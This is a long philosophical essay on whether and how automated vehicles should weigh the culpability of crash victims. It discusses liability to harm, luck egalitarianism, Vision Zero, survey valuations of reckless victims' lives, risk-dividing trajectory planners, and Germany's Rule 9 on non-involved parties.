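The argument about reckless drivers depends on the premise that it is wrong to accept more innocent deaths in return for saving a larger number of culpable people. The more plausible defense of this premise is that endangering an innocent person is harder to justify than endangering a reckless one, who has less reason to complain about a danger he created. Kauppinen gives a detailed account of this kind. Another defense, that an innocent person's death is a worse event than a drunk driver's, is hard to believe, since both people lose the rest of their lives and both may leave children behind.

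### Losing a right without deserving harm

Kauppinen takes the idea of liability to harm from the ethics of self-defence. A person is liable to a harm if she has lost her right against it through something she did, so that others would not wrong her by inflicting it. She need not deserve the harm. McMahan (2005) explains in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* that if someone deserved to die, there would be a reason to kill him even if nobody had to die, but liability alone gives no such reason.

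In Kauppinen's case Reckless, three students race home from a party and jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver, Ricky, can't brake in time. She can miss them only by steering onto the footpath, where a man called Sven is walking back to work. If only the numbers mattered, she should steer towards Sven. Kauppinen thinks this would be wrong, because the students' recklessness forced the choice on her. They don't deserve to die for a bit of fun, but it is fairer for them to bear the risk than for Sven to.

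Lost Runners has the same layout. Three men running the Stockholm marathon follow misleading signs off the course and jump over a barrier in front of a car. They have good reason to think the road is closed to traffic. The driver can avoid them only by steering towards one man, Ned. The runners caused the emergency just as the students did, but they couldn't have known it. Kauppinen concludes that they keep their rights, and that the driver should steer towards Ned because that puts one person at risk instead of three.

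What separates the students from the runners is moral responsibility. On Kauppinen's account, a person is at least minimally responsible for a dangerous situation if she meets three conditions:

- She was in a position to know that her action carried a non-negligible risk of creating such a situation.
- She could have done something else without unreasonable cost to herself or others.
- She acted voluntarily.

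The running students fail the condition about knowledge. If they had been running from a terrorist attack, they would have failed the condition about alternatives. Someone who meets all three conditions is liable to harm when a crash is inevitable and the risk can be shifted to her. Kauppinen adds a presumption that anyone who can shift risk from people who aren't liable to people who are must do so, and must never shift it the other way. Other duties can override this presumption. For example, a father may not have to steer towards his own reckless child.

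Kauppinen defends this partly by asking who could reasonably object. The students could easily have avoided the danger by looking before they jumped, while Sven had done nothing that called for caution. Kauppinen also mentions that ignoring responsibility would give people less reason to avoid creating danger. That consideration seems weak in the case of drunk drivers, who already drive despite risking their own deaths.

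### Which lives are the right ones

Kauppinen's doubt that automation would save "the right lives" is narrower than the objection about drunk drivers. To follow his principle, a vehicle would have to tell the students from the marathon runners, which means working out what people knew and intended. He thinks humans are fairly good at this and that computers will not be for some time, so automated vehicles would sometimes put the risk on the wrong people.

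Kauppinen still doesn't reject automation. If no benefit to others could justify violating someone's rights, as Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin hold, automated vehicles would have to stay off the roads until they could judge recklessness about as well as people can. Kauppinen finds that conclusion too dramatic. Societies accept some violations of rights to reduce harm, so the injustice may be tolerable if these crashes are rare and the safety gains are large. He also suggests that humans could take over where collisions with people are likely, though he concedes this would probably mean more accidents.

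Such crashes are probably very rare, because the driver must have enough time to work out why people are in the road and choose where to steer, but not enough to brake. Kauppinen's everyday examples of quick judgment, such as resenting an inattentive passenger who bumps into us on the underground, mostly involve reactions after the event. A computer can also get Reckless right without any insight into the students' minds, since it will spare Sven if it brakes and stays in its lane. The same computer will handle Lost Runners badly, as will most human drivers.

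### The careful driver who loses control

McMahan's best-known example is a driver who maintains his car well and always drives alertly. A freak failure sends the car towards a pedestrian, who can save herself only by blowing up the car. McMahan thinks the driver is liable to be killed, although he is not culpable at all, because he chose to drive a car weighing a couple of tons and knew there was a tiny risk of losing control.

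McMahan admits that the difference between the driver and the pedestrian is slight, since the pedestrian could also have stayed at home. But if one of them must bear all the harm, it is fairer that the driver does. If the pedestrian could survive by injuring the driver and accepting a minor injury herself, she might have to do that rather than kill him. Liability comes in degrees, and a culpable driver is liable to more harm than an unlucky one. A man who makes a phone call, not knowing that a villain has wired his phone to a bomb, isn't liable at all, because phoning people is not a risky kind of activity.

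On McMahan's account, reckless drivers are liable to a considerable degree, careful drivers to a small degree, and most pedestrians and child passengers not at all. The objection to automation depends on a different division, between reckless drivers and everybody else. Kauppinen counts the users of automated vehicles as slightly liable too, and thinks they should bear the risk before people outside the vehicles do. If he is right, many of the adult passengers who are innocent according to the objection have a slightly weaker complaint than a pedestrian has. People outside the vehicles have the strongest complaint, and fewer of them die under system A than now.

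McMahan's work gives some support for discounting harm to a liable person. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, he considers a victim who can stop an attacker either by breaking the attacker's arm or in a way that does less harm but injures a bystander. McMahan thinks the victim should break the arm. So it can be right to choose a larger harm to a liable person over a smaller one to an innocent person, at least when one of them must be harmed.

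### From one crash to a whole transport system

That last condition makes the principle hard to apply to automation. McMahan describes a villain who pulls the trigger of a gun that he doesn't know is empty. Even if the attempt makes him liable, it would be unjustified to kill him if his victim knew the gun was harmless, because his death would achieve nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether an attacker can be liable to a harm that nobody needs to inflict. But *Should you stand your ground*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains that even those who think he can be still treat necessity as a limit on what others may do to him.

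When a drunk driver hits a tree and dies, his death protects nobody else. If a driverless taxi had taken him home safely, the risk would not have passed to a bystander, so nothing in Kauppinen's principle counts against saving him.

Someone could reply that a choice between transport systems can resemble Ricky's choice. If the only way to keep reckless drivers alive were a fleet that ran over more pedestrians, the pedestrians would bear the consequences of other people's recklessness. System B, in which pedestrian and cyclist deaths rise by 40 percent, is close to this case and seems wrong under Kauppinen's presumption against moving risk from liable people to others.

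Even there, the comparison with Reckless is imperfect. The students are responsible for the situation in which Ricky has to choose, but a drunk driver isn't responsible for a software fault that makes a taxi fail to detect a cyclist. He may be part of the reason society wants automated vehicles, but so is a commuter who wants to read on the way to work.

Another difficulty is that a regulator who approves a fleet decides for many years ahead, and many of the people who would otherwise drive drunk in those years haven't done so yet. Some are still at primary school. Nobody can lose a right through something she has not done, so these people can't be liable when the regulator decides. A regulator also has more options than Ricky, such as slowing the vehicles down or requiring alcohol detectors in ordinary cars.

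Kauppinen's principle therefore adds only a little to the case against system B, because pedestrians would have a strong complaint no matter whom the system saved. Their complaint is somewhat stronger if they bear the harm from other people's recklessness. The principle has very little force against a system that makes bystanders safer.

### The negligent driver left to die

Kauppinen also draws on luck egalitarianism, the view that people should bear the costs of their choices but not of bad luck. Richard Arneson's *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000) describes the luck egalitarian ideal as a society where people's prospects differ only because of voluntary choices or faulty conduct for which they are responsible. Luck egalitarians distinguish option luck, the outcome of a gamble someone chose to take, from brute luck, which befalls people whatever they choose. Being hit by the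 truck would be bad option luck for the students but bad brute luck for Sven.

In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson attacks this view with a case about a road crash. A driver makes an illegal turn and hits another car. The ambulance crew learn that he was at fault and uninsured, so they leave him to die by the road. Under the strict version of luck egalitarianism that Eric Rakowski defends, she argues, they do him no injustice. Anderson agrees that there are practical reasons to treat everyone first and settle fault later, so she changes the case so that the driver is on a respirator and a court has found him at fault. On the strict view, he still has no claim of justice to further treatment.

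Luck egalitarians can reply that most of them already favour compulsory insurance, to protect people from their own imprudence. *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism* gives a further reason for treating everyone through a tax-funded health service. If hospitals just rescued the uninsured, careless people could leave the rest of the community to pay for them, whereas a tax makes everyone contribute in advance. Such a service would save the driver, but Anderson's complaint is partly about the reason for saving him. She thinks a society that treats its members with equal concern doesn't abandon one of them for being imprudent, whatever the effect on other people's bills.

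Anderson's case doesn't refute Kauppinen, because he is concerned with harm that must fall on somebody. If the hospital had only one respirator and both the driver and the woman he hit needed it, Kauppinen's reasoning would favour giving it to her, but with two respirators he could agree with Anderson that both should be treated. Her criticism applies more strongly to the objection to automation. A society that rejected a technology that protected everyone, on the grounds that too many of its beneficiaries had been reckless, would be doing something rather like leaving the driver at the roadside.

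Anderson also points out that, under the strict view, firefighters injured at work and people whose houses flood would get no public help if they chose the job or the place. On the roads, the same view would presumably discount the deaths of motorcyclists, who chose a dangerous way to travel, and even of someone who cycles to work along a road without a bike lane. Very few people who worry about innocent victims would want to discount that cyclist's death.

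### A death sentence for carelessness

Another objection is that death is disproportionate to most careless driving. Someone who glances at a phone for two seconds has done wrong, but a court would probably only fine her if she were caught before anyone was hurt. McMahan's account allows for this, since the less responsible a person is, the less harm others may do to her. In Reckless, the students' deaths can be proportionate only because the alternative is Sven's death. If no one else's life were at stake, their recklessness would give no reason to let them die.

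Kauppinen's conditions also leave much room for excuses. Addiction may make drinking less than fully voluntary. It is a weaker excuse for driving afterwards, because a man who knows he will get drunk can leave his car at home. But by the time he decides how to get back, his judgment is badly impaired. Some drivers who are far over the limit in fatal crashes are probably dependent on alcohol, though the statistics don't show how many.

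A driver's youth also matters, because a 17-year-old with three friends in the car may know the rules well and still be much worse than an adult at resisting a dare. Road crashes kill about 1.3 million people a year worldwide and are the leading cause of death between the ages of 5 and 29, according to *Why egalitarian philosophers and the rest of us should be more concerned* (Blog of the APA, 2025). The young victims include children on foot and teenagers who drove too fast.

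Even someone who accepts that culpability matters can't reduce the weight given to every drunk or speeding driver's death by the same amount. The reduction would have to depend on each driver's age, illness, knowledge and alternatives, which nobody investigates properly for people who have died.

### Vision Zero

Vision Zero, the road-safety policy Sweden introduced in the 1990s, aims for a road system in which nobody dies or suffers a serious long-term injury. In *Automated Vehicles*, Lie, Tingvall and colleagues (2022), some of whom helped design the policy, explain how it divides responsibility. The people who design and run the road system are always ultimately responsible for its safety, and road users are responsible for following the rules. If road users fail to do so, through ignorance, inability or unwillingness, the designers must take further steps to prevent deaths and serious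 injuries.

Engineers put a barrier down the middle of a fast road so that a driver who drifts across hits steel cable instead of an oncoming car. The barrier protects a drunk driver as well as the people in the other car, and nobody has to decide whether he deserves it. Where pedestrians mix with cars that have today's safety systems, Lie and colleagues hold that speeds must stay below 30 km/h, because people usually survive an impact at that speed.

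Lie and colleagues think that blaming victims helped keep road safety a low priority: "The fact that there is a guilty part has blinded many." They estimate that Swedish deaths would fall by at least a quarter if nobody broke the speed limit and by another quarter if nobody drove under the influence. They see these deaths as a reason to fit cars with technology that detects speeding or impaired drivers and limits what they can do, whereas a defender of the objection might consider them the less important half. Sweden's road death rate has fallen from about 17 per 100,000 people in the mid-1960s to about 2, although much of that fall came before Vision Zero.

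Vision Zero is a policy for designing roads, and it doesn't prove that culpability is morally irrelevant. It also offers little help with a forced choice between Sven and the students, because it aims to prevent such choices. But choosing a transport system is much more like designing a road than like steering Ricky's truck. Vision Zero shows that a government can hold drunk drivers fully responsible in court and still count their deaths in full when it plans roads.

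Its designers do distinguish between drivers and passengers. Lie and colleagues observe that society seems more concerned to protect passengers, who are innocent, than drivers, who are active participants, and that trains and planes are much safer than cars as a result. They suggest that fully automated cars should aim for about a twentieth of the present risk of travelling by car. On this view, the innocence of future victims is a reason to demand a very safe system rather than to prefer today's roads.

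### What the public thinks about reckless victims

Most people seem to give less weight to the deaths of reckless victims. The best evidence comes from British railways, where more than three quarters of those who die are behaving irresponsibly or illegally, a category that includes suicides. The industry's safety body, the RSSB, wanted to know whether it should spend as much to prevent those deaths as passenger deaths. Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010), in *Assessment of the Value for Preventing a Fatality (VPF) (T616 Report)*, put this question to a nationally representative sample of 1,033 people in face-to-face interviews in June 2006. A parallel online survey of 1,957 people produced very similar results.

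The researchers asked people to choose between two safety programmes with the same cost, each of which would prevent ten deaths over ten years. For example, one might save responsible passengers and the other adult trespassers. If someone preferred one programme, the researchers reduced the number of deaths it would prevent until the person considered the two equally good. A person who thought saving two passengers was as good as saving ten trespassers valued preventing a trespasser's death one fifth as much as preventing a passenger's.

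Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013), in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*, give the pooled results relative to a baseline of 1, which is the death of a responsibly behaving adult passenger in an accident that killed nobody else.

| Victim | Value relative to a responsible passenger |
|---|---|
| Adult passenger who tripped and fell from the platform | 0.86 |
| Child trespasser taking a shortcut | 0.70 |
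| Child trespasser committing vandalism | 0.51 |
| Adult trespasser taking a shortcut | 0.41 |
| Adult passenger leaning out of a window | 0.40 |
| Adult who jumped from the platform to commit suicide | 0.34 |
| Drunk adult passenger who fell from the platform | 0.33 |

The respondents valued a child taking a shortcut more highly, at 0.70, than an adult doing the same, at 0.41. The closest case to a reckless motorist is a driver who behaves irresponsibly at a level crossing, and Covey and colleagues also put that ratio at about 0.4.

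These ratios probably don't measure culpability alone. Respondents valued a suicidal person's life slightly less than a trespasser's, though suicidal people are often ill and hardly reckless in the ordinary sense. Some respondents may have thought suicides were harder to prevent, or that the person wanted to die. The drunk passenger also differs from a drunk driver, because the passenger mainly endangers himself. People might give a drunk driver's life even less weight, but the survey didn't include one.

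The Moral Machine, an online experiment that Awad and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2018, collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Participants saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. They tended to spare pedestrians crossing legally over those crossing illegally, but this preference was weaker than the preferences for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of illegal crossing.

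The railway surveys are better evidence about automation than the Moral Machine. They used representative samples, while the Moral Machine was open to anyone who found its website. Their questions were also about spending on safety, which resembles a choice between transport systems, whereas Moral Machine participants chose whom to kill in a single crash. And someone who crosses an empty street against a red light is at fault but not very culpable.

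Neither result shows that reckless people's lives matter less. Moral Machine participants also tended to spare executives over homeless people and athletes over overweight people, and they spared dogs more often than criminals. Nobody should programme a car or choose a transport policy on the basis of those preferences. Surveys can help a regulator predict which technologies people will accept, and they may deserve some weight in dividing public money between two safety programmes. They can't show that a trespasser has lost a right, because that depends on what the trespasser did.

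British officials have been reluctant to act on such preferences. The researchers recommended valuing preventing an irresponsible victim's death at about 40 percent of the normal figure, but Jones-Lee and Spackman report that RSSB kept one value for everyone, apparently because it doubted it could defend the discount in law. RSSB's *Cost of safety impact*, guidance on the costs of trespass, gives a weight of 1 to each of the 57 people who died while trespassing in 2017/18 and 2018/19, excluding suicides. The government likewise values the safety of rich and poor people equally, although richer people are willing to pay more for it.

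### How much a discount would change the result

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a culpable death should count for less. Let w be the weight of a culpable death compared with an innocent one, so that w is 1 if they count equally and 0 if culpable deaths don't count at all. Of every 100 people who die now in the invented example, 60 are innocent and 40 are culpable. Under system A, 70 people die and all are innocent. The comparison is then:

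60 + 40w now, against 70 under system A

System A is worse than the present system only if w is below 0.25, that is, if a reckless driver's life is valued at less than a quarter of a bystander's. System A is still better at 0.4, roughly the figure from the railway surveys, where the present system scores 76, and at 0.33, the lowest ratio in the table, where the present system scores about 73.

More generally, let c again be the culpable share of today's deaths and r the fraction by which automation cuts total deaths. If everyone who still dies is innocent, automation reduces the weighted total when:

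r > c(1 − w)

The table shows how large a cut in total deaths this requires. In the 18 percent column, only America's drunk drivers count as culpable. The 40 percent column uses the share from the example.

| Weight of a culpable death | Cut needed if 18% of victims are culpable | Cut needed if 40% are culpable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any cut | Any cut |
| 0.4 | 11% | 24% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 30% |
| 0 | 18% | 40% |

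Giving less weight to the deaths of culpable victims could change the judgment of a system that was only 10 or 20 percent safer than human drivers. It would not matter for a system that halved deaths, unless more than half of today's victims were culpable.

The discount matters even less for real drunk driving, because drunk drivers also kill other people. If everyone counts equally, a fleet that prevented every American death in a drunk-driving crash could increase all other crash deaths by about 44 percent before the total rose. With a weight of 0.4 for the drunk drivers, the limit would be about 28 percent. With a weight of zero, which counts only innocent deaths, it would still be about 17 percent.

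Weighting deaths in this way also has two serious faults. It gives systems A and B the same score, although only system B puts pedestrians and cyclists in more danger. It can also count an improvement as a loss. Suppose ten people would die driving drunk, and driverless taxis would cut this to five without affecting anyone else. With a weight of 0.4, the ten drunk drivers' deaths count as 4. The five who die in the taxis are innocent passengers, so their deaths count as 5. The weighted total rises from 4 to 5, even though half of these people are saved and nobody is worse off.

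One could avoid this result by still discounting the deaths of people who would have driven drunk. If five of system A's 70 victims are former reckless drivers, its total becomes 65 + 5w, and system A counts as worse only when w is below about 0.14. But this gives less weight to the deaths of sober passengers because of drunken journeys they never made.

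## How a vehicle's own manoeuvres move risk between people

A vehicle can move risk from one person to another without making any mistake. When it overtakes a cyclist, leaving her more room brings it closer to oncoming traffic. When something falls into the road, braking hard makes the vehicle less likely to hit the object but more likely to be hit by the car behind. Human drivers make these choices by instinct, and each makes them slightly differently. A fleet running the same software makes them the same way every time, so a slight bias towards protecting one group of road users can, over enough miles, change who gets hurt.

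### Keeping away from trucks

Goodall takes an example from a 2014 patent by Dmitri Dolgov and Christopher Urmson. An automated vehicle is in the middle lane of a motorway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To minimise the total danger, it moves within its lane, away from the truck and towards the car, presumably because a crash with the car would be less severe. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars. This seems unfair to Goodall, even if it is legal, because it transfers risk without anyone's consent.

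Suppose, as an invented example, that a fleet drives ten million miles a year with a truck on one side and a small car on the other. If its vehicles keep to the centre of the lane, they hit ten trucks and ten small cars. One in ten truck crashes kills one person, as does one in 50 small-car crashes. If the vehicles keep a few inches further from trucks, they hit seven trucks and 14 small cars. Expected deaths fall from 1.2 a year to 0.98, but deaths in crashes with small cars rise by 40 percent, from 0.20 to 0.28. This is a small transfer of deaths, although no vehicle has malfunctioned. The driver of a small car could not notice it, because her chance of a crash rises by only four in ten million for each mile she spends beside such a vehicle.

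Following distances can have the same effect. Goodall imagines a vehicle that leaves a longer gap behind cars that do a lot of damage in a collision. These are mostly heavy cars, so a disproportionate share of the vehicle's crashes would be with small, cheap ones, whose owners may be poorer. In another of Goodall's cases, a vehicle has to hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A vehicle programmed only to minimise harm would always hit the one with the helmet. It is odd to put people in more danger because they took precautions, or because their cars do less damage to others.

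Someone has to choose the numbers a vehicle uses to weigh risks. A 2015 Google patent describes a vehicle that has stopped behind a truck and could change lanes to see the traffic light. The software multiplies the magnitude of each possible bad outcome by its probability. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 percent, which gives a penalty of 1. Losing a useful camera view has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10 percent, which gives the same penalty. Goodall warns that these values are only examples and that real vehicles may not use them. But he likes the method because investigators could read the numbers after a crash and officials could have them changed.

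### A planner that weighs everyone's risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to build a fair division of risk into the software that chooses a vehicle's path. Their planner works in four steps:

1. It generates many candidate paths and estimates, for each path, the risk to every road user nearby.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level, and the planner uses it only if there is nothing better.
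3. It calculates a cost for every path in the best level available.
4. It chooses the path with the lowest cost, follows it for one time step and then plans again.

The limit in the second step can by itself rule out a manoeuvre. If overtaking a cyclist would be too risky, the vehicle stays behind her, no matter how much this delays its passengers.

A person's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. To get the probability, a neural network predicts where each road user is likely to go and how uncertain that is. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the chance of a serious injury, which the researchers estimated from American crash records. They used separate formulas for people inside vehicles and people outside them, and deliberately left out age and sex. One important input is how abruptly a collision changes each party's speed. For road user A, hit by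 road user B, the change is:

Δv = v × m_B / (m_A + m_B)

Here v is the speed at which the two vehicles come together, and m_A and m_B are their masses. If a two-tonne automated vehicle and a one-tonne car collide at 10 metres per second, the car's speed changes by 6.7 metres per second and the automated vehicle's by 3.3. In a collision with a 20-tonne truck at the same speed, the automated vehicle's speed would change by 9.1 metres per second and the truck's by 0.9. So in Goodall's example, the automated vehicle's own passengers probably gain most from keeping away from trucks.

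The planner takes the highest value of probability times harm along the path as a person's risk. It doesn't add up the risks at each moment because the chances of hitting that person from one moment to the next are not independent.

### The cost of a path

The cost of a path normally combines risk, comfort and speed of travel. If no valid path is left, only risk counts. The risk part is:

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

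- J_B is the average risk of all the road users, so it favours the path with the least danger overall.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between each pair of road users, so it favours an equal division.
- J_M is the worst harm anyone could suffer on that path, however unlikely. The planner raises it to a power of at least 1, which usually makes it smaller.
- J_R is a discount for people who are responsible for the danger. It multiplies each person's risk by a number r, from 0 up to just below 1, and adds up the results.

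The weights w_B, w_E and w_M set how much each consideration matters. Geisslinger and colleagues leave them for society to decide.

Suppose a vehicle with one passenger overtakes a cyclist while a car approaches in the other lane. If the vehicle passes close to the cyclist, the risks in millionths are 1 for the passenger, 6 for the cyclist and 1 for the oncoming driver. If it moves further out, each person's risk is 3. Moving out raises the average risk from 2.7 to 3, but reduces the average difference between two people's risks from 3.3 to zero. With these two terms weighted equally and the other two left out, passing close scores 6 and moving out scores 3. The planner chooses the lower score, so the vehicle moves out and the risk is divided more fairly.

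That seems reasonable, but the same formula can give a bad answer. A path on which all three people had a risk of 5.9 would score 5.9, which is still lower, and so better, than the score for passing close. The passenger's and the oncoming driver's risks would rise almost sixfold, while the cyclist's would hardly change. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. The planner would usually have a better path available, and a smaller w_E would make the problem rarer.

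### How responsibility enters the calculation

The planner can assign responsibility to a road user for three reasons. First, it works out the area each person can physically and legally reach. If a collision would happen outside that area, the person has probably broken a traffic rule. Second, it gives every motor vehicle a small responsibility value, r, that depends on its mass, since heavy vehicles bring more danger to the road however well people drive them. Third, it takes into account room for manoeuvre, as when a car behind could avoid a rear-end crash and the car in front could not.

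Geisslinger and colleagues think the discount is fair and would discourage people who know that automated vehicles will stop from stepping out in front of them. They leave the size of r for each offence to later research.

The discount applies to the average but not to the equality term. If the cyclist in the example were riding on the wrong side of the road and had an r of 0.5, her risk of 6 would count as 3 in the average and still as 6 in the equality term, and the vehicle would still move out for her.

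The printed formula also contains a mistake. It doesn't divide the discount by the number of road users, as it does the risks being averaged. With three people, an r of more than a third would make the discount larger than the responsible person's whole share of the average, so that part of the cost would fall as the risk to her rose. Geisslinger and colleagues say that their planner never tries to increase a responsible person's risk for no benefit, but to ensure this, the discount must also be divided by the number of road users.

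### The test in 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with two others in 2,000 simulated scenarios. A "selfish" planner minimised only the vehicle's own risk, and a "standard" planner ignored risk. The scenarios covered city streets, country roads and motorways. Some were recorded from real traffic, and others were written to be dangerous. The researchers left out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users didn't react to the vehicle, so they didn't test the discount for responsible people. They gave the other principles equal weight.

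Most of the risks were close to zero, so the comparison used the 100 highest for each group. Both planners that considered risk made everybody safer than the standard planner did. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner left the vehicle with about the same risk or slightly more, and third parties with much less. Vulnerable road users gained the most, although their risk was still higher than the vehicle's because a collision would hurt them more.

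The results from the simulated crashes were less clear. They mostly matched the estimated risks, but vulnerable road users suffered about as much harm under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this similarity partly to the small number of crashes and partly to errors in the risk model. The test is good evidence that the planner reduces the risks it calculates, but weak evidence that it would protect real pedestrians.

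### Risk from the other driver's point of view

Later critics objected that the planner's principles can conflict and that the researchers had taken some of them out of context. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, also criticise the 2022 planner for estimating every risk from the automated vehicle's point of view. Suppose the vehicle overtakes a slower car through that car's blind spot and pulls in ahead. The automated vehicle's sensors have tracked the slower car throughout, so the move looks safe. But the other driver didn't see the vehicle coming and may be in more danger than the planner calculates.

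Tolksdorf and colleagues also say that the earlier planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party. This seems mistaken, because the planner's harm formula gives the lighter party the larger change in speed.

Researchers built a planner with three settings. The egoistic setting counts only the vehicle's own risk, the altruistic setting counts only the risk to others, and the collective setting averages the two. They ran it through 683 scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions, 71 involved merging traffic and 65 came from recordings of an American motorway. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the vehicle's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and lowered the risk to every other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. The altruistic setting produced the most risk overall. It put the vehicle in much more danger but did not make other people consistently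 safer than the collective setting did.

The settings also changed how the vehicle drove. At one T-junction, the egoistic vehicle turned in front of an approaching car, while the collective one waited. When merging, the collective vehicle took a narrow gap if other drivers could easily predict what it would do. Otherwise, it slowed down and took a larger one.

These results suggest that a vehicle can make other people safer with a modest increase in risk to its passengers. But the percentages refer to the planner's own risk scores, not to injuries. The other cars in the simulation did not react, and the researchers had to set by hand how well their drivers could predict the automated vehicle, because methods for estimating this are still at an early stage. The three settings also provide more evidence about people in cars than about people on foot.

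### How people want the risk divided

Geisslinger and colleagues suggest asking road users how to set the weights. Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl have done something similar in experiments that Krügel (2024) describes in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*. They gave each of 1,011 Americans one case in which either five people or one person had to be put at risk. Some cases involved a runaway trolley, and others involved an empty self-driving car approaching a narrow stretch of road with five road workers on one side and one on the other.

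| Case | Chance of hitting the five | Chance of hitting the one | Chose to put the one at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Trolley | 99% | 100% | 91% |
| Trolley | 20% | 100% | 49% |
| Self-driving car | 1% | 1% | 90% |

As the danger to the five fell, fewer people chose to put the single person at risk. Krügel finds it notable that about half still did so when the five had an 80 percent chance of escaping. But a 20 percent chance of death for five people equals one expected death, the same as the certain death of one person, so people counting expected deaths would be expected to split evenly. The answers for the self-driving car followed the same pattern when the chance of hitting the five fell from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, so people seem to judge small everyday risks much as they judge certain deaths.

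The other experiment was closer to Goodall's example. A representative online sample of 1,807 people in Germany saw pictures of a self-driving car between two other road users and used a slider to position it. Red bars showed how the chance of hitting each one changed as the car moved. The middle position gave the lowest chance of any collision, and a follow-up study confirmed that people understood this. Across 29 situations, participants in the main experiment still placed the car closer, on average, to whichever vehicle had fewer people in it.

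Participants' answers did not depend on whether they had to imagine themselves inside the self-driving car. This is surprising, because Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues found in 2016 that people approved of vehicles that would sacrifice their passengers to save a greater number of pedestrians, but didn't want to buy one. People may be more generous when they face a slightly higher risk rather than certain death. They may also be more generous when answering a survey than when buying a car.

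Participants gave a cyclist only slightly more room than a car with one person in it, which seems too little given how much worse a collision would be for the cyclist. They also preferred to give fuller vehicles more room, but a fleet that did this would always drive a little closer to people who travel alone, and over many miles some of them would be hurt as a result. The 2022 planner avoids this problem because its harm formula does not include the number of people in a vehicle, but this also means it would treat a full bus as a single road user.

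### Whether passengers should bear more risk than bystanders

Kauppinen considers a case in which the risk has to fall entirely on one person. Jerry maintains his self-driving car well, but a freak failure sends it off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The computer must either let the car hit Janey, probably killing her, or steer it into a ravine, probably killing Jerry. Kauppinen thinks it should normally choose the ravine because Jerry, like McMahan's careful driver, is slightly liable to harm although he is not to blame, while Janey is not liable at all.

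If Jerry had been driving, he might have been allowed to save his own life, since morality may not require people to sacrifice themselves. But a programmer is not protecting her own life and has no special duty to Jerry. Kauppinen therefore thinks that a driver may do some things in an emergency that a programmer may not build into a car. Users could choose a setting that protected others even more than the default, but not one that guaranteed their own survival at a bystander's expense.

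Jerry's liability is slight, so it seems harsh for him to bear all of the risk. Kauppinen suggests a lottery in which the computer steers towards Jerry with a probability of, say, 4/5 and towards Janey with a probability of 1/5. A human driver couldn't do this in an emergency, but a computer easily could. Over ten such crashes, the lottery would put about eight passengers and two bystanders in mortal danger. Under a fixed rule, all ten would be passengers.

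The lottery reflects the difference in liability, but it would be hard to defend to Janey's family. The software could have ensured that the car missed her, but it steered towards her because of a random number. Kauppinen doesn't explain why the ratio should be four to one rather than, for example, 50 to one.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would object that Jerry did only what every other user did and had worse luck. Kauppinen replies that luck may excuse Jerry from blame without making it fair for Janey to bear the harm from his journey. This is persuasive if the passenger is an adult who could have taken the train. It doesn't work for a child in the back seat, who didn't choose to make the journey, and it is weaker for a disabled man who has no other way to get to hospital. Kauppinen allows for the disabled man's case, because he holds people responsible only if they had a reasonable alternative.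 A vehicle that followed his principle would therefore need some information about its passengers.

Like the choice between Sven and the students, such cases are probably very rare. The principle could matter more in everyday driving, where it would support giving pedestrians more room even if this slightly increases the risk to passengers.

### People involved and uninvolved in a crash

Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, also want to protect Janey, but without relying on Jerry's responsibility. They reply to Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who argue that all cars should minimise harm because nobody knows what their own position will be in a future crash, and this rule gives everyone the best chance of survival.

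Hübner and White compare this with the philosopher John Harris's survival lottery, in which a computer picks healthy people at random and doctors kill them for their organs. Harris's lottery, like the lottery for a fatal medical experiment, seems abhorrent even though it improves everyone's chances. Hübner and White conclude that a car shouldn't be allowed to drive into a café to save the people on the road, even if fewer people would die. They would still have the car minimise harm among the people already involved in the crash.

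They offer two ways to decide who is involved, without choosing between them. The first draws on Philippa Foot's distinction between a right not to be harmed and a weaker right to be helped. Here, people are uninvolved if they would be safe as long as the car took no action. This might forbid swerving even into a neighbouring lane. The second draws on Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea that people's claims depend on their circumstances. Here, people are uninvolved if they could reasonably expect to be safe where they are and did not choose to enter traffic. That protects people on the pavement and in the café, but not the driver in the next lane.

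The first reading is hard to apply to a computer that compares many paths at every time step. Staying in the lane is just one of those paths, so it is unclear what counts as "no action". The second reading gives a pedestrian on a marked crossing less protection than one on the pavement, because the person crossing has stepped into the road. Yet that person may never ride in a car, and has to cross the road somewhere.

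The distinction also does little to address small shifts of risk between road users. In Goodall's example, the truck driver and the driver of the small car have both chosen to enter traffic, so both are involved on the second reading. Hübner and White's rule for involved people is to minimise harm, but the vehicle moved towards the small car because it was already following that rule.

### Rule 9 of the German ethics code

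*Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of a German government commission, draws a similar line. Its Rule 9 states that people who take part in creating the risks of mobility "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". It also forbids a vehicle to choose between victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission's rules are recommendations and don't bind manufacturers, as Bird & Bird's *Guidance notes on automated driving published* (2017) explains.

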